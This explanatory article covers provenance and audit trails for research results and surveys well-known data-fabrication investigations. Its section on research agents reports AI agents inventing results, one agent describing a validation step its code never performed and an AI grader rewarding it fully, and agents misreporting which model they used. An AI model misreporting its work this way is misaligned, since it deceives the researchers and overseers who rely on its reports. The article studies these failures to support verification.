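# Tracing every reported number to a logged run: provenance and audit trails for research by people and AI agents

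## What does it mean to trace a reported number to a run?

Provenance is the record of which data, code, settings and steps produced a result. Laboratory scientists have traditionally kept this record by hand, in notebooks. In computational research, where the experiment is a program, software can write most of it automatically as the program runs. Tracing a reported number means following the record back from the number in the paper to the run that produced it. Authors do this to find their own mistakes, and other scientists do it to repeat the work. Universities and journals do it when they suspect that nobody carried out the experiment.

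Tracing reported numbers to runs has drawn new attention because of research agents, which are AI systems that plan experiments, write and run code, and report the results with little human help. Some now produce complete manuscripts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of these systems, *Autonomous Research Agents*, that it is no longer enough for an agent to finish a research task, and that someone must also be able to verify its claims.

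### One number, followed back

The abstract of a hypothetical paper contains the sentence "Our classifier reaches 87.2% accuracy." A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and this one labeled 218 of 250 test items correctly (218 / 250 = 0.872). The quoted sentence is a claim, which here means any checkable statement in a write-up, whether it is a number, a figure, a description of method or a conclusion.

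The sentence repeats a cell in the paper's results table. An analysis script filled that cell by reading the value 0.872 from a metrics file, multiplying it by 100 and printing the result to one decimal place. The evaluator wrote the metrics file, which holds three entries (218 correct, 250 tested, accuracy 0.872). An evaluator is the code and test data that turn an experiment's output into a score. This one compared each of the classifier's 250 predictions with the correct label and counted the matches.

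The evaluator produced its count during run R17. A run is one execution of an experiment's code, with its own identifier, inputs, settings and outputs. Executing the same script again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) would be a new run, R18, and it may well get 215 items right. The files that a run uses or produces are its artifacts. For R17, these include the test set, the trained classifier, the predictions and the metrics file. While R17 executed, software also recorded its settings, metrics, messages, times and status in an experiment log. The status matters because a run that crashed halfway can still leave a readable metrics file.

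The log links R17 to the code version, data hash and settings that define the run. The code version identifies the exact state of the source files. The data hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the test file. Changing a single label changes the hash, so anyone with a copy of the file can confirm that it is the one R17 read. A matching hash shows that the file is the same, but its labels could still be wrong. The settings include the seed and the number of passes over the training data.

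Each of these links can break. An author can retype 87.2 as 82.7. The analysis script can read R16's folder because somebody forgot to update a path. A programmer can edit the code without saving a new version, so the identifier in the log refers to different code from what ran.

A binding is an explicit, machine-checkable link from a claim to the log entry or artifact that supports it. Without one, a patient reader could still trace the number by hand, but would have to guess at file names. In the example, the binding could be a tag on the sentence in the draft that names R17, its metrics file and the accuracy entry, so that a program can fetch 0.872, round it and compare the result with the reported number. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Google that attaches tags of this kind while it writes, each pointing to something like a log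 line or an entry in a score file. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) instead keeps a registry of every value its runs produced, which the writing agent can read but cannot modify. It rejects a draft if the abstract or results contain a number with no matching entry. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that ordinary logs record actions but not the connection between a claim and its evidence.

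Not every claim leads back to a log. Meng and colleagues distinguish four types by the evidence that each requires:

| Type of claim | Example | Where it must lead |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "reaches 87.2% accuracy" | a recorded output, such as the metrics file of R17 |
| Methodological | "we use a three-layer network" | the code that implements it |
| Citation | "an earlier study found the same" | a publication that exists and fits the description |
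| Conclusion | "our classifier beats the older method" | other supported claims, joined by reasoning that holds |

The conclusion in the last row needs R17, a second trace for the older method's accuracy, and a check that both methods were tested on the same items. *Science One Framework*, by two of the Google researchers (Meng and Pfister, 2026), reduces the standard to two requirements: every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain must support the claim. A tag that led from "87.2% accuracy" to R17's accuracy on its own training data would meet the first requirement but not the second.

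### Three separate questions

Checking a reported number involves three questions: whether the number matches the record, whether the record shows what really happened, and whether the result means what the paper says it means. Each question needs different evidence, and answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. They are easy to confuse because a paper with a tidy trail of files looks sound in every respect.

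Matching a reported number to a run is nearly trivial when there is one run. It gets harder with many, because the right value can belong to the wrong experiment. On 250 test items, accuracy changes in steps of 0.4 percentage points, so only 21 scores are possible from 82% to 90%. If forty runs all score in that range, some must share a score. A program that searches the authors' files for "0.872" may find it in a run that used another model or dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) therefore separates checking that a value appears somewhere in an agent's files from establishing that it came from the result the sentence describes, and only the second counts as tracing.

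A check for a match can also be inconclusive. If somebody deleted R17's folder to free disk space, the 87.2% could still be correct, but nobody could confirm it. According to *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), missing records make a claim unverifiable but do not by themselves establish a mismatch. Results from automated checkers need the same caution, because a checker can miss a link that a person would find.

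Even if the number matches the record, the record may not be genuine, because anyone with permission to write to its files can type "218 correct" into one of them. Several kinds of evidence can help show whether it is genuine. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what created, changed or deleted data, kept so that others can review it. An attestation is a signed statement that particular code ran on particular inputs and produced particular outputs. Re-execution means running the same code on the same data again to check whether it gives the reported result.

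A genuine record can still come from something other than the experiment the paper describes. R17 may have run without error but trained a much simpler model than the one in the methods section, or no model at all. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that automated experiments can produce outputs that look quantitative but aren't scientifically meaningful. Re-running the code does not help much here, because a script that prints 0.872 as a constant will print it again.

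Finally, even if R17 is authentic and trained exactly the classifier that the paper describes, the result can still mean less than the sentence suggests. For example, 60 of the 250 test items may also have been in the training data. This is called leakage, and it inflates the score because the system under test had information about the test answers. The evaluator may have a bug that counts an empty prediction as correct. The code may contain stored answers to known test cases, which Meng and colleagues treat as a violation of the task's rules because it raises the score without solving the problem. Or the researchers may have picked R17 afterward as the best of forty attempts.

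Readers can overinterpret the number even when none of these faults is present. With 250 items, the usual 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 87.2% is about four percentage points either way. That calculation assumes the items are a fair sample of the inputs the classifier will receive in use, which no log entry can establish.

### Fabrication, falsification and selective reporting

US regulators use narrower terms than "fraud," the word people often use when a number fails one of these tests. The current federal definitions for health research are in the Department of Health and Human Services regulation *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), known as 42 CFR Part 93. Institutions must apply it to allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026.

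The regulation defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." In the example, it would be fabrication if no run had scored 218 and an author typed 87.2% into the table or invented a metrics file to go with it. Falsification covers manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record gives an inaccurate picture of the work. An author who finds 209 correct answers in R17's metrics file and changes the entry to 218 has falsified a result. HHS defines the research record to include raw data and laboratory notebooks as well as the journal article.

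Selective reporting means presenting some runs and leaving out others in a way that misleads. The regulation has no separate entry for it, but the word "omitting" in its definition of falsification covers the serious cases. Whether leaving out runs is misleading depends largely on what the paper tells its readers. Every project discards runs that crashed or only served to find bugs. A paper may properly report the best of forty runs if it says so, but it misleads readers if it presents that run as typical.

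A finding of research misconduct requires more than a false number. According to the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026, there must be a significant departure from the research community's accepted practices, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must make the allegation more likely true than not. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The definition of misconduct excludes honest error, so an author who accidentally copied R16's accuracy into R17's row has not committed it. *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), from the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases for HHS, therefore requires institutions to determine the accused person's state of mind.

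Under the regulation, destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the person did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records also counts if the person claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Deleting a folder to save disk space, before anyone has raised a doubt, meets neither condition.

These rules cover only biomedical and behavioral research with Public Health Service support, so they don't cover a typical machine-learning paper. They also apply only to people, so when an AI agent invents a result, the legal question concerns the researcher who used it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) states that researchers who intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI tools in ways that deviate from accepted practice may commit misconduct. Its examples include generating data with AI and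 claiming to have obtained the data another way. On that reading, a scientist who knows that an agent sometimes makes up numbers and submits its draft unchecked takes a legal risk as well as a scientific one.

Studies of AI agents use the same vocabulary with a different test. They usually measure mismatches between a report and the files behind it, without trying to establish intent. For example, one task in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for research agents, requires the agent to use a particular language model. If the agent uses another model and reports that it used the required one, the scoring rules count this as fabrication. Under the federal definition, that mismatch would be the start of an inquiry. Many studies of agents also count invented references among the worst failures. However, *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, Mondaq's legal summary of guidance that ORI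 issued in August 2026, explains that references are generally not "data or results," because they do not arise from the study's own inquiry. A literature review can be an exception. In studies of agents, then, it is safest to read "fabrication" as meaning that a claim disagrees with its record or lacks a record it should have.

### Why research agents make the matter pressing

People invented results long before computers did research, but one change is that it now takes less work. A person who makes up a paper still has to write it, while an agent can quickly produce one with tables and a plausible methods section without running an experiment. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable*, writing speed no longer limits the output of research agents, and the remaining limit is whether anyone can verify the text before it contaminates later work.

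Errors in the manuscripts are also hard to find by comparing one section with another. Research agents work in stages, and each stage uses the previous stage's output. If the analysis stage misreads R17's metrics file, the table, the abstract and the discussion will all contain the same wrong number. Meng and colleagues note that such a paper appears coherent because the error is consistent throughout.

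Peer reviewers mostly read the paper carefully and judge its prose, tables and argument. They seldom check the logs, and often aren't given any. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, reports an audit in which reviewers compared every claim with the paper's code, logs and raw outputs. According to *FARS*, this comparison exposed problems that ordinary peer review cannot.

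Automated grading has the same weakness, and it can affect how agents behave. Developers often score an agent's reports with another AI model, and they may use the scores to choose between agents or train them. If the grader sees only the report, an invented robustness check scores as well as a real one and takes no computing time. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent compared two historical texts and reported an extra validation step, a catalog of 30 environmental remarks in Dugdale and 14 hereditarian assertions in Estabrook. The code contained no such catalog, only two short lists of 10 and 11 features, which the agent had scored itself. The grader never checked the report against the code and gave the report full reward on every dimension.

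## What have notebooks, raw data and file metadata revealed about fabricated research?

Laboratories had rules for keeping notebooks long before software wrote experiment logs, and most of those rules guard against later changes to the record. The notebook is bound and has printed page numbers, so removing or inserting a page leaves a sign. The scientist writes in ink and dates each entry. She makes entries during the work, because a note written a month later may describe what she expected to see or what would suit the paper. To correct a value, she draws a single line through it so that it stays readable, writes the new one beside it, and adds her initials, the date and often a reason. She also draws a diagonal line through blank space at the foot of a page to prevent later additions.

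In many industrial laboratories, a colleague who understands the work but has no part in it then reads and signs the page. The witness can confirm that the page existed on that date with those words on it, but usually not that the measurement was right. Patent law encouraged this practice because, until 2013, the United States favored the first person to invent something over the first to file, and a witnessed page was good evidence of a date.

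University laboratories have mostly treated these rules as good practice, but they are law for safety studies that support applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA issued its good laboratory practice regulations in 1978, after inspectors found serious problems in the records of commercial testing companies. Staff must record data directly, promptly and legibly, and sign and date each entry. If they change an entry, they must keep the original readable and give a reason. The laboratory must archive its raw data so that a reviewer can rebuild the report from the first observations. It also needs a quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, to check their work.

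Inspectors sum up the principles as ALCOA:

| Principle | What it requires | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | the record identifies who made each entry, and when | entries that nobody has to answer for |
| Legible | others can read the entry, and any value it replaced, for as long as the record must last | erasure and overwriting |
| Contemporaneous | people make the entry at the time of the work | reconstruction from memory, and backdating |
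| Original | the laboratory keeps the first recording or an exact copy | a tidied transcription that stands in for the data |
| Accurate | the entry reflects what happened, and any edit is documented | errors and silent adjustments |

A longer version, ALCOA+, adds that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. A laboratory's records are incomplete, for example, if it repeats a test until a drug batch passes and keeps only the last result.

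Computers removed one of these protections, because typing a new value into a spreadsheet cell leaves no crossed-out number. The FDA responded in 1997 with 21 CFR Part 11, a rule on electronic records and signatures. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, so that the person who changes a value doesn't write the account of the change. Changes may not obscure earlier information, and the organization must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect it. Access restrictions keep out unauthorized people and make it possible to tie an action to a person. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, show its date, time and meaning (approval, for example), and stay linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record.

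Part 11 covers records that FDA rules require, not a psychologist's spreadsheet or a physicist's data folder. Even where it applies, the audit trail won't show that a value was false when someone first typed it in. None of the cases below came from work under these rules, so the investigators had to use whatever records survived.

### Schön: the same noise in different experiments

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies, reported a series of spectacular results on organic transistors, superconductors and transistors made from single molecules. In the spring of 2002, other physicists noticed that graphs in his papers looked the same although they were supposed to show different devices. The curves matched even in their noise, the small random fluctuations in any measurement. Two devices may behave alike, but noise should differ even between two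 measurements of the same device.

Schön called the duplication a clerical error and offered replacement figures, according to Salon (2002), and told the journal *Science* that he had done nothing wrong. Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. Its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) appeared that September. The committee examined 24 allegations involving 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations.

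Some of Schön's curves had appeared more than once under different labels, sometimes multiplied by a constant. Other "measurements" followed a mathematical formula too closely to have come from an instrument. The committee asked for the notebooks and raw files that could have settled the matter, but found that Schön had not kept systematic laboratory records. He had deleted nearly all his original data files and said his old computer lacked room for them. No working device remained to repeat the measurements on. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct. Schön admitted mistakes but maintained that the effects he had reported were real.

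Weiss reported in *Science News* that the committee treated the failure to keep records as itself a violation of accepted scientific practice. Yet missing records had earlier helped Schön. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* reports that managers already knew of some problems with his work in autumn 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. They convened the committee only after they learned of the similar figures. The repeated noise was much harder to attribute to carelessness, and without raw files Schön had no evidence to counter it.

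### LaCour: a survey firm with no record of the survey

In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia. It reported that a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser could make voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months. LaCour said he had measured the change with repeated online surveys of thousands of people.

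David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to run a similar study but couldn't get nearly as many people to respond. They contacted the survey firm they believed LaCour had used. The firm didn't know of the project and had never employed the person LaCour had named as his contact. In May 2015 Broockman, Kalla and Peter Aronow of Yale published their findings as *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*. The report also showed that the first wave of answers was statistically indistinguishable from an older national survey, and that the later waves looked like the first with well-behaved random noise added.

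Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. He wrote in his request that LaCour claimed to have accidentally deleted the source file from his account at Qualtrics, a survey software company, but that a Qualtrics representative had found no evidence of a deletion. *Science* retracted the paper that month over LaCour's objection. LaCour admitted making false statements about his funding and about payments to participants, but he stood by the results and said he had destroyed the raw data to protect participants' privacy.

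Privacy rules sometimes require researchers to delete data, but deletion doesn't normally remove every trace of the work. A survey of thousands of people also leaves contracts, invoices and correspondence, mostly held by people other than the researchers.

### The insurance mileages: two fonts and no round numbers

One of the best-known forensic analyses of a spreadsheet examined data from a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In it, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form rather than the bottom. In the paper's third study, an insurance company, The Hartford, asked customers to report their cars' odometer readings. The dataset had 13,488 rows, one for each policy. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those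 who signed at the bottom, which the paper took as a sign of honesty because customers have a reason to report fewer.

In 2020, a later team that included the original authors posted the spreadsheet online. Anonymous researchers downloaded it and brought their findings to Data Colada, a blog by the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who published the analysis in August 2021.

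The spreadsheet held two odometer readings for each car, an older one and a new one from the experiment, and the difference between them was the miles driven. A graph of real mileages has a hump, because most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive very little or a great deal. The graph of these mileages was flat. For the first car on each policy, 134 customers had driven between 10,000 and 10,500 miles and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000. Nobody had driven more than 50,000 miles. Excel's random-number function produces this pattern when a user asks for whole numbers from 0 to 50,000.

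The final digits also suggested fabrication. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it, and many of the older readings ended in 00 or 000. The new readings showed no sign of rounding, so if they were real, thousands of customers had been as likely to report 17,498 as 17,500.

The file also mixed two fonts. Of the older readings for the first car, 6,744 were in Calibri and 6,744 were in Cambria. Rows in one font closely matched rows in the other. For example, each of the 22 Calibri customers with four insured cars had a Cambria counterpart whose mileage was higher on all four cars, always by less than 1,000 miles. Data Colada simulated a million random ways of splitting the fourth-car readings between two fonts, and none made the halves as similar as they were in the file. Only the Calibri readings contained round numbers. Data Colada concluded that someone had copied the Calibri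 rows, added a random number of up to 1,000 to each mileage, and pasted the result in as new customers, apparently without making the fonts match.

All of this requires the individual rows. Tests that need only the averages in a published table are a separate method, and they could not have detected the fonts in a data file.

Data Colada acknowledged that it could not tell from the spreadsheet who had fabricated the data. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, which left him, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company as the possible source. The file's properties listed Ariely as its creator and Mazar as the last person to modify it. Mazar then supplied a February 2011 email in which Ariely had sent her an earlier version with the same rows and the same two fonts. That version's properties listed only Ariely. Such metadata identify the account that saved a file,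 which may not belong to the person who made up its contents.

Ariely agreed that the data were bad but denied falsifying them. According to his account in The Duke Chronicle (2021), the company had collected, entered, merged and anonymized the data before sending them to him. Two years later, the company checked its own copy. *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?* (Fountain, 2023) reported that the insurer, The Hartford, had supplied data on about 3,700 policies. By that count, even the 6,744 Calibri rows can't all describe genuine customers. The company said that its data had been "manipulated inappropriately" and that fabricated entries had been added, and its statement implied that this happened after it sent the file. Ariely replied that his only involvement with the data was obtaining the file.

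In *About the investigation of my work*, a statement Duke University approved for posting, Ariely (2024) wrote that Duke's investigation had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used falsified data. The investigators did conclude that he should have done more to prevent faulty data from being published.

Old Excel files have since led to the retraction of another of Ariely's papers, a well-known 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination. In 2006 he emailed the study's data to Kyle Hyndman, then a doctoral student, who kept the files. Data Colada's *Fake data*, an index of the blog's posts on the subject, describes three Excel files, each last saved by the user "Dan Ariely." Data Colada published evidence of tampering in them on August 31 and September 2, 2026. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that his co-author Klaus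 Wertenbroch found the evidence convincing and had already asked for a retraction, which the journal issued on September 2. Ariely said the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how it had happened.

### The Gino datasets: row order and a hidden file

Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, had run a laboratory experiment with 101 participants for a different study in the same 2012 paper. The three bloggers examined it in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), the first of four posts alleging fraud in papers she had co-authored. Gino denies having falsified data.

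The posted spreadsheet appeared to be sorted by experimental condition and then by participant number, with a few exceptions. The bloggers flagged eight rows in the two signing conditions: two that shared a participant number and six that looked out of sequence. These eight rows favored the paper's hypothesis extremely strongly, as would be expected if someone had moved participants between conditions to create an effect.

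To test that idea, the bloggers looked inside the Excel file. An .xlsx file is a zip archive of smaller files, and one of them, calcChain.xml, lists the order in which Excel calculates the cells that contain formulas. If a column has formulas in rows 2 to 11 and a user drags the row 7 formula down to row 12, Excel still calculates that cell between the ones in rows 6 and 8, according to the post. A cell's position in the list can therefore show where a row used to be.

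Row 70 of the spreadsheet held participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, that row came between rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 in the control group. Participant 7 would fit there if they had originally been in the control group. Participants 51 and 52 likewise came between participants 50 and 53 of the control group, although the spreadsheet placed them in the two signing groups. One of the six rows had apparently moved within its own condition, which couldn't have changed the result, and the bloggers offered no firm explanation for it.

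In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino disputes nearly every step of Data Colada's argument. She writes that participants filled in paper forms and that assistants probably typed them in from stacks without sorting the file electronically. In that case, a few misplaced sheets would explain the order of the rows. She accuses the bloggers of choosing rows that suited them and leaving out the control group, and she counts ten suspicious rows where they counted eight. She adds that ordinary use of Excel can scramble calcChain, and that about two-thirds of the rows in her file have at least one entry out of order.

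She has a point about calcChain. Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* explains that Excel may reorder the list when a user edits or recalculates a workbook, and that different combinations of edits can produce the same list. CalcChain also has no times or names, and Microsoft designed it to speed up calculation, so it is not an audit trail. Still, general reordering doesn't readily explain why several of the disputed rows would land in the exact gaps where their participant numbers belong. Misfiled paper doesn't explain it either, because those rows would then have been in the wrong order in Excel from the beginning.

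Gino also argues that she had no motive, since the study's findings hold without the suspicious rows. Her own reanalysis supports this only in part. Claimed travel expenses still differ significantly between the groups if her ten rows are removed, but not if the bloggers' eight are. The results for the study's two other measures of cheating hold up either way.

The experiment took place in 2010, and Gino says the paper forms no longer exist, so nobody can settle the argument by checking the participants' original answers.

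Qualtrics's servers did hold the original answers for a 2020 study. Gino and two colleagues had asked 599 people to write about their hopes, their duties or an ordinary day, and then to rate how "dirty" or "inauthentic" a professional networking event made them feel. Harvard hired a forensic firm, which compared the responses in Gino's Qualtrics account with the dataset she had posted online. The firm matched participants by their short essays because the Qualtrics file had no participant numbers.

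Harvard's 1,288-page report became public through the lawsuit, and Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, went through the comparison of the two versions of the dataset. The published effect existed only in the posted version. The versions differed in 168 rows, and the key ratings differed in 104 of those. The hypothesis predicted high ratings in the group that wrote about duties, where the ratings had changed from all 1s to all 2s for 58 people and to all 3s for another 18. It predicted low ratings in the group that wrote about hopes, where 16 people's ratings had changed from high to very low.

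Gino suggested to Harvard that someone with access to her Qualtrics account might have altered the data there, in which case the posted file could be the accurate one. She also said a research assistant might have made an honest mistake. Simmons tested the first explanation against the few words participants had written about their feelings, which nobody seems to have altered. One participant wrote "dirty" and had a rating of 7 out of 7 on that item in the Qualtrics file, but 1 in the posted file. Across the 104 altered rows, the words matched the Qualtrics ratings and contradicted the posted ones. Anyone who tampered with the Qualtrics data would therefore have had to replace ratings that contradicted the words with ratings that matched them. Simmons was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he wrote this, but anyone can check the data he used.

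The original data also corrected some of the suspicions. In the dataset for a 2015 study, 24 rows gave "Harvard" as the student's class year, and the bloggers noticed that these rows supported the hypothesis unusually well. The Harvard Crimson reported that, according to the forensic firm, 20 of the 24 were original responses rather than invented ones. In eight of those 20, the published dataset contained altered values in other columns.

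### The lawsuit and the disputed file

Harvard placed Gino on leave in 2023, and that August she sued the university and the three bloggers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. On November 2, 2026, Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of her remaining claims without a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He wrote that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" but emphasized that he had not determined whether she committed research misconduct.

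Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on her breach of contract claim. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, she argues that three of the four papers fell outside Harvard's six-year limit on allegations. For the fourth, the 2020 study, she says Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed. As of November 30, he had not entered a final judgment.

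Harvard's counterclaim was also still pending. Harvard accuses Gino of defamation and of giving it a falsified dataset to rebut the charges. On October 1, 2023, she announced on her website that she had found an Excel file with the correct data for one of the disputed studies, and that Harvard had used the wrong file. Harvard alleges that she fabricated the file and put it on her laptop. She later took the announcement down but has not withdrawn her claims about the file.

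The technical evidence comes from Julian Ackert, a forensic analyst whom Harvard hired. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarizes Ackert's report, though Simonsohn, one of the bloggers Gino had sued, isn't a neutral reader of it. Harvard copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. The disputed file was only in the 2024 copy. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents.

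An Excel file has two "last modified" dates, one that Excel stores inside the file and one in the operating system's catalog. Saving the file updates both. According to Simonsohn, copying it updates only the operating system's date, so that date can be later than Excel's but not earlier. In this case, Excel's date was September 23, 2023, and the operating system's was July 17, 2010. Ackert concluded that someone had manually set the operating system's date back.

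The 2023 date alone would prove little, since Gino could have found an old file and saved it again. But Mac computers keep a log of system activity. According to the report, someone opened the laptop at 5:31 p.m. on September 23 and plugged in a USB drive a minute later. Eighteen seconds after that, the user copied the disputed file from the drive over the existing one. The court has not ruled on these claims. Harvard has separately asked for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence, and the judge is expected to hold a hearing before deciding.

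### Imanishi-Kari: when the forensic reading failed

Forensic work on records can also lead to a finding that is later overturned. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four colleagues published a paper in *Cell* on antibody genes in mice. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found notebook pages that seemed to contradict it. The dispute led to congressional hearings, and document examiners from the US Secret Service analyzed the notebooks.

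The examiners studied inks, impressions left by handwriting on the sheets beneath, and printed paper tapes of radiation counter readings. They compared the print and color of Imanishi-Kari's tapes with those in other researchers' notebooks, and concluded that some of hers were older than the dates on their notebook pages. The Office of Research Integrity relied in part on this work in 1994 when it found her responsible for 19 acts of misconduct and proposed to bar her from federal research money for ten years.

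Imanishi-Kari denied fabricating anything. She said that she kept disorderly records, collecting results on loose sheets and tapes and putting them into notebooks later, with dates that were sometimes approximate. In June 1996 an appeals panel of the Department of Health and Human Services overturned the finding on every count. It held that the office had not proved its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, and it was not persuaded that the tape comparisons were strong enough to support the conclusions drawn from them. The panel also criticized the *Cell* paper, noting many errors in it.

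She broke the rule that notebook entries be made at the time of the work, which exists partly to protect the scientist. If she had dated each tape and pasted it in on the day, the examiners would have had little to interpret. But a page assembled late can still hold real data. To show that the data aren't real, an investigator needs a reliable record to compare them with. The Secret Service had only other people's tapes, while the forensic firm in the Gino case had the survey platform's own copy of the answers.

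### Traces that nobody thought to remove

In most of these cases, the revealing evidence was a by-product of ordinary work. Schön's graphs included the noise in their data, Excel stored fonts and a calculation order as part of its normal operation, and The Hartford routinely kept a copy of the file it had sent out. Whoever altered the data probably didn't know these traces existed, or forgot about them.

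This protection is fragile. The known cases are those in which somebody slipped, so we can't tell from them how many people were more careful. Publishing a detection method also shows people how to evade it. Anyone who has read about calcChain can paste the values into a new workbook, which won't contain the old list. Copies held by an insurer or a survey company are harder to alter, because that requires access to someone else's system. If Harvard's account of the disputed Excel file is right, in 2023 someone knew to set back the operating system's date but overlooked the second date, inside the file.

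## How do workflow systems and experiment trackers record where a result came from?

In the Gino and LaCour cases, investigators reconstructed a dataset's history from traces that other software and other companies happened to keep. Provenance software is designed to record that history as the work happens. Research groups built many such programs separately, and each stored its records in its own way. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for these records.

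### The PROV vocabulary

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the PROV data model, which starts from three types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a web page or a car, with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organization or a piece of running software. An AI research agent and the student who started it are therefore both PROV agents.

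Relations connect the types. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what happened, not what somebody planned. The run R17, which produced the 87.2% accuracy in the earlier example, looks like this in PROV:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| R17 | used | training set, test set, source files, settings |
| predictions | wasGeneratedBy | R17 |
| metrics file | wasGeneratedBy | R17 |
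| metrics file | wasDerivedFrom | predictions, test set |
| R17 | wasAssociatedWith | the researcher who started it |
| table-making | used | metrics file |
| results table | wasGeneratedBy | table-making |
| results table | wasDerivedFrom | metrics file |

Each row is one or more arrows in a graph, and most of them point back in time. A reader who starts at the results table can follow the arrows to the metrics file, then to R17, and then to the test set. If somebody finds five wrong labels in the test set, a program can follow the arrows in reverse to list every run that used it and every table that depends on those runs. The corrected test set is a new entity with its own hash, so old and new results don't get mixed up.

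An activity's output doesn't always derive from everything the activity used, so PROV separates *used* from *wasDerivedFrom*. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. R17 might likewise load a word list at the start and then ignore it. PROV requires some influence before a derivation holds, but it doesn't specify how to establish that influence. PROV is only a vocabulary, and a person could type all eight rows for a run that never took place, so the graph's reliability depends on how the software captured it.

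### Workflow systems

A workflow system requires the scientist to describe an experiment as separate steps, each with named inputs and outputs, and then runs the steps itself. Because it starts every step, it can record what ran, when, and on which files. The description of the planned steps is called prospective provenance, and the record of what actually ran is called retrospective provenance. *YesWorkflow* (2015) points out that workflow systems naturally supply both.

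The best-known systems of the 2000s, Kepler, Taverna and VisTrails, let scientists draw their experiments as boxes joined by lines. Biologists used Taverna to chain web services that other institutes ran, and many of those workflows stopped working when the services changed or closed. VisTrails also saved every change to the workflow, so a user could return to the version that produced a particular image. All three are now mostly of historical interest. Most scientists kept writing ordinary scripts. *A Survey on Collecting, Managing, and Analyzing Provenance from Scripts* (Pimentel, Freire and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the workflow systems' steep learning curve and the work of wrapping each outside tool so that the system could call it.

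Snakemake and Nextflow, which are popular in genomics, replaced the boxes with text files. A Snakemake rule names the input files, the output files and the command that turns one into the other. For R17, a rule called "evaluate" might list the trained classifier and the test set as inputs and metrics.json as its output. Snakemake matches file names to order the steps, and it runs only those whose outputs are missing or out of date. Nextflow gives each task its own folder, named after a hash of the task's inputs and script, and keeps the command, its messages and its exit status there.

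These systems record the connections that the programmer declared. If the evaluation script opens an old label file that the rule doesn't mention, the graph has no arrow for it. A manual edit can also look like a normal result. Suppose R17 got 209 items right, and somebody changes 209 to 218 in metrics.json. The file is now newer than the results table, so the next time anyone runs the workflow, Snakemake will by default rebuild the table from the edited file, and the two will match.

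### Tools that watch the script

Other tools record what a script does without requiring changes to it. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues demonstrate one, noWorkflow, with a short Python program that compares rainfall in Rio de Janeiro in 2013 and 2014. The user types `now run experiment.py` instead of `python experiment.py`, and the program produces the same chart as before. noWorkflow numbers the run and stores the script, the operating system and Python versions, the environment variables, and every library the script depends on. It also copies each file the script reads or writes and names the copy after a hash of its contents, so it stores identical files only once.

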